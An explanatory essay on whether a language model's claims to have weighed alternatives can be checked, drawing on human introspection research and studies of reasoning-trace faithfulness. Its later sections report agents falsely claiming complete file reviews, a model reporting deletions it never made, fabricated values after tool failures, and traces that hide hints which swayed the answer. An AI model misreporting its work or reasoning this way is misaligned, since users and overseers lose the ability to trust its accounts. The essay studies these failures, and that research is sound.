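# Can a language model's claims about the alternatives it considered be verified?

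## What a claim to have considered an alternative says

Large language models often mention alternatives when they explain a choice. For example, a model recommends one design and adds that it also weighed another, usually with a reason for rejecting it. A *consideration claim* is a model's report that it weighed option X before choosing option Y. People use such reports to find faults in a system and to decide how far to trust its answer. Both uses assume that the report is related to how the model reached its choice.

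Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to store sensor readings on a small device. The assistant writes the code and adds, "I considered a hash map but chose a sorted list because memory was tight." A hash map computes a storage slot from each item's key, which makes lookups fast but leaves some slots empty. A sorted list packs the items together in order but takes a few more steps to search. The assistant's reason is sound, but it is also a textbook trade-off, so a model could write that sentence without having considered a hash map.

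### How a model comes to write such a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, go through a single step. The model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions. The model then takes the final list at the last position, *h*, and compares it with a learned list *w* for each token *i* in its vocabulary. That gives a score, *z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is a learned constant, and the scores become probabilities:

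*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A separate routine, the decoder, picks a token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Every alternative gets some probability at every step, so in a very weak sense the model always "considers" all of them. In a toy example from the tutorial, a customer-service system has four possible next moves. Looking up the order gets a probability of 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking a question 0.142 and refusing the request 0.019. All four numbers come out of the same multiplication, so the 0.202 does not mean that the model compared escalation with anything. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a standard pass through the layers applies the same operations in the same order and does not search or branch at random. The activations may still carry information about several options side by side, but showing that requires separate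 evidence.

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same loop produces the trace, token by token. The trace is useful because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it continues, so a calculation in the trace can affect the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the model trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. A model can do this sort of weighing in text. For example, if the trace contains an estimate of how much memory a hash map would need, later tokens can depend on it.

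A *later explanation*, written after the choice, comes from a new computation. When the programmer asks "Why not a hash map?", the model runs again on a text that now includes its own answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever drove the choice. The model could infer a likely reason from the answer, as any reader of the conversation could. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. That claim seems too strong given how the models work. Attention gives the later computation access to the activations at earlier tokens, and whether a model uses that access is an empirical question.

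Researchers commonly distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. Either can occur without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it. An explanation can also be faithful when the reasoning it describes is mistaken. If the assistant chose the sorted list because it wrongly believed that the device had little memory, its sentence would be a faithful account of a bad decision.

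### Where the claim appears

A model may claim to have considered an alternative in its reasoning trace, in its final answer or a summary of the trace, or in reply to a later question. In the trace, the claim comes before the answer and may help to cause it. A line such as "a hash map would be faster, but its spare slots use too much memory" can be part of how the model weighs its options, or it can have no effect, if the model would have chosen a sorted list whatever the line contained.

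The model writes its final answer after the trace, with the trace in view. The sentence about the hash map may condense several paragraphs of real comparison, or it may make a single passing mention look like a comparison. Users of commercial models usually cannot check which, because the companies do not show them the trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model and never shown to the model that did the reasoning. OpenAI also offers summaries and withholds the raw reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with an optional summary. Someone who reads "considered a hash map" in such a summary is reading one model's account of another model's text, so an error could come from either model.

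When a question about alternatives comes in a later turn, the model's explanation depends heavily on whether the earlier trace is still in its *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to while it writes. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep earlier reasoning by default, while the service removes it for older Opus models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also have access to reasoning from earlier turns by default, but its earlier models do not. If the service has removed the trace, the model recomputes the activations for its old answer from text that lacks the reasoning. Anything the trace contributed to the choice can then affect the explanation only through the words of the answer.

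### Inventing an option and leaving one out

A report about alternatives can go wrong by *invention*, naming an option the model never considered, or by *omission*, leaving out one it did consider. If the assistant's computation never involved a hash map, the sentence is an invention. If the model also considered a small database and rejected it because the programmer seemed to dislike databases, the sentence omits this.

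The claim "I considered a hash map" is false only if the model invented that alternative. It remains true if the model also considered five other options, so omitting them can mislead but doesn't make the claim false unless the model adds that it considered nothing else. An investigator checking for invention can look for the option named in the report, while one checking for omission must find an option that nobody has named. An option's absence from the text is also weak evidence about whether the model considered it. Eftekharizadeh makes this point about causes that an explanation doesn't mention. The model may never have engaged the unmentioned factor while explaining, or it may have used the factor without naming it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

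Neither error requires an intent to deceive. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when people sincerely give false accounts of their own reasons, and writers on language models have borrowed the term.

### Five parts that need separate evidence

The assistant's sentence bundles together several assertions about what happened, and some can be true while others are false:

1. The model represented the hash map as an option.
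2. The choice was still open at that time.
3. The model evaluated the hash map.
4. The stated reason, tight memory, mattered to the rejection.
5. The report derives from that process and is not a plausible guess.

A model can represent a concept without representing it as an option. If the programmer's message mentions hash maps, the activations will probably carry that information whatever the model does with it. The claim to have considered a hash map is true only if, in this run, the model represented it as something the code might use. The finished code cannot show this. Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice* that a choice does not reveal which alternatives a system represented, and that representing an alternative, processing it and being guided by it are separate matters.

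A choice can be called open at some point in a run if the outcome still depends on what comes next, so that when the model is restarted from that point with fresh random draws, a fair share of the runs end with a hash map. A choice can be open in this sense even though the model's weights, the text so far, the computing conditions and the decoder's random draws together determine how any single run ends. At some stage, the share of runs that end with a hash map falls to almost nothing. The *commitment point* is the stage after which the final answer hardly ever changes. A trace that goes through the faults of hash maps after the commitment point reads exactly like deliberation, but the weighing it describes is very unlikely to change the answer.

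To evaluate the hash map, the model must compute something about its merits, such as how much memory it would use. A model can mention an option and reject it without doing this. "Could use a hash map, but let's go with a sorted list" contains no assessment of the hash map, so any assessment the model made happened in its activations.

The stated reason is the part of the claim that comes closest to specifying how to test it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, observes that when someone rules an option out by naming what it lacks, we can supply what was missing and see whether the decision changes. Here that means telling the assistant that the device has plenty of memory and asking again. If it now picks a hash map, memory mattered. If it does not, memory may still have mattered, because the programmer may also want the readings in time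 order, which a sorted list provides, and either consideration may have been enough by itself. Even a reason that passes this test does not show that the model considered the rejected option, since tight memory can push a model towards compact data structures even if it never considered a hash map.

The origin of the report is the easiest part to overlook, because a report can be correct and still fail it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separates *accuracy* from *grounding*, which requires that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate, but it may write this only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass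 in In-Context Introspection*, describe a related failure called *causal bypass*, in which the report relies on signals that correlate with its subject but have no causal connection to it. This could happen in the coding example. The memory limit in the programmer's message can shape the assistant's choice, but the assistant can also use that message to explain the choice later. The explanation would then be correct without drawing on the choice at all. Such a guess will do well in ordinary cases but fail in the ones that matter most, because it would still cite memory if the assistant had picked the sorted list out of some quirk of its training.

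Accounts of introspection differ on how directly a report must be connected to the internal state it describes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal chain from the state to the report, but allows that chain to run through the model's own writing. Its example is a model that infers its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen, from the style of a text it has just produced. Lindsey excludes such cases by adding a criterion, *internality*, which requires that the influence not pass through what the model has already written. For a claim to have considered an alternative, the looser standard seems right when the weighing took place in the trace, since rereading a record of the process is a good way to report on it. The stricter standard matters when the weighing left no text.

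### What each kind of access can reach

Most people who read a model's claim to have considered an alternative have only the text, often without the reasoning trace. Anyone who can send the model new requests can also edit the question and rerun it. Restarting from the middle of a trace is harder because it requires the raw trace and a service that will continue a partly written reply, which Anthropic doesn't allow for Claude 4.6 and later models. Reading or altering activations requires the model's weights, which in practice means working at the developer or using a model whose weights are public.

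More access to a model does not by itself verify a claim that it considered an alternative. Eftekharizadeh sums up the gaps as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Information about the hash map may be present in the activations. An analysis may attribute an effect to a few components, and disturbing those components may change the output. None of these findings alone establishes that the model used the information about the hash map. The entries below therefore list what each kind of access can provide evidence about, not what it can prove.

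| Part of the claim | Text only | Ability to rerun | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represented the hash map as an option | Yes, if the raw trace names it; silence settles little | Indirectly: other runs may choose it | Yes: look for it before the choice |
| The choice was still open | Hardly: the order of sentences is only a hint | Yes: restart from that point many times | Yes: check whether the final choice is already readable |
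| The model evaluated the hash map | Only an evaluation written in the trace | Indirectly: alter the written evaluation and continue | Possibly, for evaluation that left no text |
| Tight memory mattered | Only to catch a contradiction, such as a question that sets no limit | Yes: change the memory limit and ask again | Yes: alter the internal signal for the limit |
| The report derives from the process | No | Weakly: see whether the report changes when the process does | Yes: alter what the decision left behind and see whether the report follows |

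## How accurate people are about the options they considered

Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own choices since at least the 1970s. In the best-known experiments, researchers asked people why they had chosen something, which tests whether people know what influenced them. Writers on language models often cite the results as a reason to distrust models' accounts of their own choices, but the results are less direct evidence about whether people can accurately report which options they considered. Checking that takes other methods, such as recording where people look.

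### Reasons given after a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also showed a strong preference for the item on the right.

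Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation work out a plausible reason for such a choice rather than remember how they decided, and that position does not seem plausible to them. The best evidence for this is that observers who only read a description of an experiment predicted reactions that closely resembled what the participants reported. If an outsider can reach the same explanation without having made the choice, the explanation gives little reason to think that the person who chose remembered anything about choosing. The explanation may still be correct, since the plausible cause is often the real one.

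Nisbett and Wilson were more open about the limits of their paper than many who later cited it. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, and they accepted that people might do better if interrupted while deciding.

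More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that introspection should be judged on the decision process itself, not on the causes of the decision. This seems right for claims about which options were considered. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers looked from left to right and, out of habit, held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. A shopper who did that and said "I looked at all four and the last one seemed best" would have reported the options accurately, even without knowing that their order had affected the choice.

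The position effect is also visible only across a group. Some shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and the data don't show which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect inaccurate reports from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the person's reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

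Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they identified in interviews afterwards are included. Most people explained a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers named *choice blindness*. Some cited features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few described the face they had picked, praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found no difference between explanations from swapped and unswapped trials in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

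The effect extends beyond faces. In 2010 the same group ran a tasting stall in a supermarket and switched the jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. During a Swedish election campaign, the researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a political survey so that their overall scores put them in the opposing camp. The voters caught no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the altered score. McLaughlin and Somerville applied the method to investments and pensions in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (2013). They also noted earlier findings that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

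### What choice blindness shows

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that ordinary explanations are confabulations too, since they resemble the ones people gave after the photographs were swapped. This resemblance is weak evidence, because two explanations can read alike even when one comes from memory and the other from the photograph in the person's hand.

Philosophers also disagree about what goes wrong after a swap. One view is that people are mistaken about which face they chose, and another is that they have changed their minds without noticing. On the second view, someone who takes the swapped-in photograph to be their choice may come to prefer it, and then give honest reasons for that new preference.

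In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 participants chose between pairs of faces with a computer mouse. In ordinary swaps, the software showed them the face they had not chosen, and they accepted it 77% of the time. In other trials, the software dragged the cursor to the wrong side but still displayed the face they wanted. They rejected that face 59% of the time, apparently trusting the cursor's movement over the face. When they saw the same pairs later, they were less likely to choose a face they had wrongly rejected, so their preferences had shifted somewhat. After ordinary swaps, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Other experiments have found preference changes that last a week, so both kinds of error may occur.

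According to Peters (2017), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people who misreport their attitudes do not notice that they are interpreting themselves, so people's feeling that they know their own minds directly cannot show that they do. This is a good reason to discount people's confidence in their self-reports, but it does not establish how often they have better access to their own minds than an observer has.

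Whichever reading is correct, an explanation of the swapped face cannot describe how the person chose the other one. The experiment is therefore evidence about where people's explanations come from. It provides little evidence about how accurately people report which options they considered, because there were only two and participants had looked at both.

### When reports are more accurate

Ericsson and Simon replied to the sceptics in 1980 with a theory of when verbal reports can be trusted. They argued that people can report what they are currently attending to, because it is still in short-term memory. They therefore recommended asking people to think aloud as they work, rather than asking for their reasons. Someone thinking aloud might say "The bigger flat... no, too far from the station", which is decent evidence that they considered the bigger flat. Someone asked "Why did you choose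 that one?" may never have had a reason in mind, and so has to infer one. On this account, Nisbett and Wilson had mostly shown that people answer badly when asked for reasons they have to infer.

Thinking aloud would be of little use if it changed the thinking. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, and found that it had almost no effect on how well people performed. Asking people to explain themselves as they went along did change performance. Relying on people's recall afterwards is riskier. Ericsson and Simon thought it could work for tasks lasting a few seconds, but Russo, Johnson and Stephens found signs of forgetting or fabrication in such accounts in 1989. Even a good recording of someone thinking aloud can miss options they dropped too quickly to mention, so the absence of an option is weak evidence that they didn't consider it, much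 as it is in a model's reasoning trace.

Better questioning may recover some of what people forget. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After one of the three swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the decision. The interviewer asked how the decision had unfolded ("What happens after this?"), but never why the student had made it. Students detected 80% of the swaps that followed such an interview, compared with 33% of the other swaps.

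The 80% includes swaps that students identified only after the researchers had revealed the trick. When they turned the photograph over, students caught 8 of 25 swaps after a long interview and 5 of 48 otherwise. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, and the students had spent half an hour picturing the right face before they saw the wrong one, which would make a swap easier to spot even if their account of the decision was poor. The experiment is good evidence that memory of the chosen option survives and that questioning can bring it back, but it is much less clear whether the recovered reasons are true.

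Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did check people's reasons against their behaviour. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, described in a table of nine attributes. A simple model of such a choice gives option A the value

*V*(A) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *x*ₖ(A)

where *x*ₖ(A) is how well A does on attribute *k*, such as size, and *w*ₖ is how much the person cares about it. The researchers worked out the weights that best predicted each person's choices, then compared them with the weights that the person reported. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

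People were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had relied on a single attribute or combined several. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, in which observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had made them. The choosers still did better, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

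So people seem to know something about their choices that a motivated observer cannot work out. This fits the argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) that theories of choice had overstated the role of unconscious influences. However, the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and the table showed every attribute. Weights estimated from 100 choices also describe a general tendency, so a person could report them accurately and still be wrong about why they turned down one particular flat.

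### Recording which options people look at

Researchers who want to know what information went into a decision often record what people look at instead of asking them. In 1976 Payne had people choose among apartments whose rent, noise level and other features were hidden in envelopes on a board. He recorded which envelopes they opened and in what order. People tended to compare the apartments thoroughly when there were only two, but when there were many, they dropped some after opening very few envelopes. Later versions of this *information board* put the facts behind boxes on a screen and log each time the cursor opens one.

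A log of which envelopes a person opened is most useful for catching made-up reasons. Someone who says they rejected an apartment because of the noise, but never opened the envelope with its noise rating, is almost certainly wrong. An opened envelope is weaker evidence that the information mattered, because the person may have read the card and ignored it. The board also makes people look up information more slowly and deliberately than they normally would.

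Eye tracking records where people look, so it doesn't need the envelopes. In 2010 Krajbich, Armel and Rangel found that the longer someone looked at one snack relative to another, the more likely they were to choose it, so gaze has some connection to the decision. But people can look at an option without weighing it. Johansson and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 people in a small computer version of the face experiment. The participants looked at the photographs before and after choosing, but detected only 37% of the swaps.

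In marketing research, a *consideration set* is the group of products a shopper seriously considers buying, which is usually much smaller than the group they have heard of. Researchers can measure it by asking shoppers afterwards which products they considered, or by watching them in a shop or using their browsing records. These methods can disagree. In 1975, Newman and Lockeman compared observations of women buying shoes with the shoppers' own answers, and found that the answers understated how much the women had searched.

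Observing people can also give an inaccurate list of the options they considered. A shopper may reject a brand from memory without picking it up, and someone browsing online may open a page by mistake. Asking about brands by name can recover missing options, but it may also prompt people to include products that had not occurred to them. Nedungadi showed in 1990 that reminding people of a brand could also make them more likely to choose it without making them like it any better.

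### Options in the brains of rats and monkeys

Neuroscientists can look for options that leave no outward sign. Many cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire when the rat is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can estimate which location their activity represents. Johnson and Redish did this in 2007 with rats in a maze. When a rat paused at a difficult junction, the represented location moved ahead of it, down one path and then the other. The activity represented places ahead of the rat more than places behind it, so it was less likely to be a memory of the path just travelled.

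In 2016, Rich and Wallis studied monkeys that had learned how much reward went with each of several pictures. They trained a statistical classifier to recognise a picture's value from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, using trials with only one picture. They then applied the classifier moment by moment to trials in which the monkey chose between two pictures. The activity alternated between representing one option's value and the other's, and the pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

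These experiments probably come closest to directly observing an animal considering an alternative. The rat experiment is evidence that the brain represented both routes, and the monkey experiment adds evidence that the brain evaluated both options. Neither shows that the brain activity caused the choice, because the researchers recorded the activity without altering it. The animals also could not say what they had considered, so there was no report to check.

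### What carries over to language models

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) compares behavioural experiments on language models to those on people, and the study of models' inner workings to recordings from single neurons. It adds that researchers can also ask models about themselves, as people ask each other. Several experiments designed for people need little change to work on models. Researchers can fit weights to a model's choices and compare them with the weights it reports. They can also give its transcript to an outside observer and check whether the observer explains the choice as well as the model does. If the model works as an agent that looks things up, its log of opened files and web pages can serve as an information board. The log is less informative about anything already in the prompt, because the model processes all of that text whether or not it bears on the choice.

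In some respects, models are much easier to study than people or monkeys. A person who makes the same choice twice usually remembers the first time, which is why Nisbett and Wilson had to rely on differences across many people. Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same text, fix its random draws and reorder the options, which can show whether position mattered in a single case. If they have the model's weights, they can also read every activation and change activations to see the effect, whereas Rich and Wallis could sample only a small fraction of a monkey's neurons.

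The swap doesn't work as well on language models. Wu tried it on both human annotators and models in 2026. The long interviews suggest that a person who receives the wrong photograph still has some memory of the right one. But if a researcher edits the choice in a transcript and reruns the model, the model may have no record of its original choice. In that case, its failure to notice the swap isn't evidence that it lacks access to decisions it really made.

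A reasoning trace also differs somewhat from thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon trusted spoken thoughts partly because speaking them hardly affected the task, but a model can use its trace to do the task.

The biggest difference between people and language models is how they learn to give reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's observers could anticipate what participants would say because both groups shared everyday ideas about why people do things. A language model has learned those ideas from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can give a fitting reason for almost any choice. People also learn from others how to talk about their reasons, but Morris and colleagues found that they know something more than an observer does. To test whether a model has the same advantage, the observer should be another language model that is at least as capable and has the same transcript, because a human observer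 would be too easy to outperform.

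## Comparing the claim with the written reasoning

The easiest way to check a model's claim that it considered an alternative is to look for that alternative in its reasoning trace. This takes a few minutes and requires only the text. The check can expose some made-up claims, but it is much less reliable for confirming true ones, because a trace can omit things that influenced the answer and include things that did not.

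### Finding the rejected option

To check the coding assistant's claim that it rejected a hash map because memory was tight, the reader should first search the trace for every name the option might have. Python programmers call a hash map a "dict", and the model may have written only "key-value lookup". Next, the reader finds where the model first settles on the sorted list and notes whether the hash map comes up before that. Finally, the reader checks whether the model evaluated the hash map, as in "A dict needs spare slots and we only have 2 KB", which matches the stated reason, or only mentioned it, as in "Could use a dict".

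Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sorted traces in much the same way in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A second language model labelled each fact in a prompt as not mentioned, mentioned or influential, using the last label only if the trace used the fact in its reasoning. They needed the middle label because models often begin by copying out all the facts in the prompt. The same distinction applies to options. If a trace opens with a list of four data structures and then discusses two, it supports a claim to have considered those two but gives little evidence about the others.

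Even when the written reasoning properly discusses an alternative, the discussion may have no effect on the choice. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is "drive", since the car must be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. In one trace that Jo describes, the model weighs walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raises the question of where the car is parked, and moves on without answering it. If the model then claimed to have considered where the car was, the trace would support the claim, even though the thought had not affected the recommendation. This result comes from one question and one model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

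Traces also leave out some of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes a mistake in a written step, then continues as if it had corrected it, without writing the correction down. A model that can do this may also be able to dismiss an option without mentioning it.

### When the provider hides or summarises the trace

For Claude models, the summary users see is about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). An option missing from the summary could easily be in the full trace, so its absence is almost no evidence against the claim. Its presence would be some evidence that the trace contains it, but wouldn't show when the model raised the option or how much it wrote about it. Someone with a serious reason to doubt the claim would have to ask the developer to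 check the raw trace. Repeating the task on an open model, whose trace is visible, can only show whether such claims tend to match traces in general.

The final answer often records even less than the trace does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed a misleading hint, and searched each trace and answer for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases only the trace contained such words, in 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source", which a long trace may contain by chance, so the true gap could be smaller. But chance matches can't easily explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. None of its 819 answers contained a search term, while 93% of its traces did.

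Only 0.5% of the cases had the words in the answer but not in the trace. This figure doesn't measure how often models invent alternatives, because the hint was in the prompt and a model that mentioned it was not inventing anything.

### Claims about actions

Models sometimes describe actions they took when considering an option, such as "I read the documentation for two hash map libraries before deciding." An agent's log of its tool calls, such as opening a file, is better evidence about these claims than the reasoning trace, and it is useful even when the provider hides the reasoning.

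In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. The researchers compared each report with the log, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and the files fitted within each model's context window.

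This is the most direct evidence here that models invent parts of their own history. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives a starker example, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota while cleaning up an email account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. These findings do not show that models are equally likely to invent the alternatives they say they considered. Falsely claiming a complete review makes unfinished work look finished. Inventing a rejected option has less benefit, though it may make the model look more thorough.

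The surrounding software can also produce false claims. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), 469 failed runs by proprietary models contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the test software accepted the answer without running the tool. Small changes to the instructions can make false claims less common. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models tool results that could not answer the question, and 14.10% of the responses made up a value or gave a false excuse. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut this to 0.87%. A similar rule might make models report more accurately which options they looked up, but there is no log for checking a claim that a model silently weighed an option.

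### Planting a hint

To find out how well traces record what influences an answer, researchers need cases in which they already know one of the influences. The usual method is to plant it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure formally, and its steps are:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick another option at random, say D, and add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
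3. Ask the question again with the hint, in a new conversation.
4. Keep the case only if the model now answers D.
5. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. One complication is that a model's answers vary between runs, so it may sometimes have switched to D anyway. Bürger and colleagues allow for this by sampling many answers with and without the hint. If *p*₁ is the share of D answers with the hint and *p*₀ the share without it, then the hint influenced at least

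*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the D answers, assuming that the model would give D without the hint's help no more often than *p*₀. If the hint raises the share from 15% to 60%, for example, *R* is 0.75. If only 30% of the traces behind those answers acknowledge the hint, then many traces have left it out. Bürger and colleagues stress that this cannot identify which ones. It measures how a model's traces behave in general and gives no verdict on any one trace.

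Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Models picked up the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the traces almost never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. They found that answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

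Newer results vary more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint in 35.5% of cases when it was presented as their own earlier answer, and in 53.9% when it was presented as an expert's opinion. The method of classifying the traces also affected the results, with three methods giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

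A trace can mention a hint without including a decision to follow it, just as it can mention an option without evaluating it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether traces included a stated intention to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Every model stated this intention less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Similarly, a coding assistant may be less likely to mention a memory limit it found in a configuration file than one the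 programmer typed.

Researchers can use the same design to test explanations that a model gives after answering. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked a model for its reasons after a hint had changed its answer. The explanations mostly didn't mention the hint.

### Incomplete traces and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava object that these tests treat an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. Any account of a large computation has to leave things out, and the reasons it does give may still have affected the answer. In their experiments on small models, at least 80% of traces were unfaithful by the standard test. For some models, more than half of those traces were faithful by other tests. One such test checks whether the model's answer changes after erasing what the model had learned about one of the written steps. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through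 a trace that never mentioned it, perhaps by changing which facts the model discussed.

Their second argument is less convincing. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that followed the hint, *c* is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 16 tries, the chance of at least one mention came close to 0.9 for one model when the hint was a professor's opinion. The other models stayed below 0.5, and extra tries barely raised the chance when the hint was hidden in metadata. More importantly, someone checking a claim usually has only one trace, which can be incomplete even if the model might have mentioned the hint in one of 15 others.

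Experiments with planted hints can detect influences that a model fails to mention, so they are directly relevant to a claim such as "these were the only things I considered." A model that often leaves out a professor's opinion may also leave out an option it rejected. But none of these experiments tests whether a model claims to have weighed an option that it is known not to have weighed, so they provide little evidence about whether the model made up its claim to have considered the hash map.

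### Contradictory reasons without a planted hint

Real prompts rarely contain planted hints such as a professor's wrong answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces by asking ordinary questions in both directions. They wrote 4,834 pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and sampled ten responses to each question. If the answers to a pair are consistent, one is yes and the other is no.

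When asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model had some tendency to answer no and produced reasons to fit that answer. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

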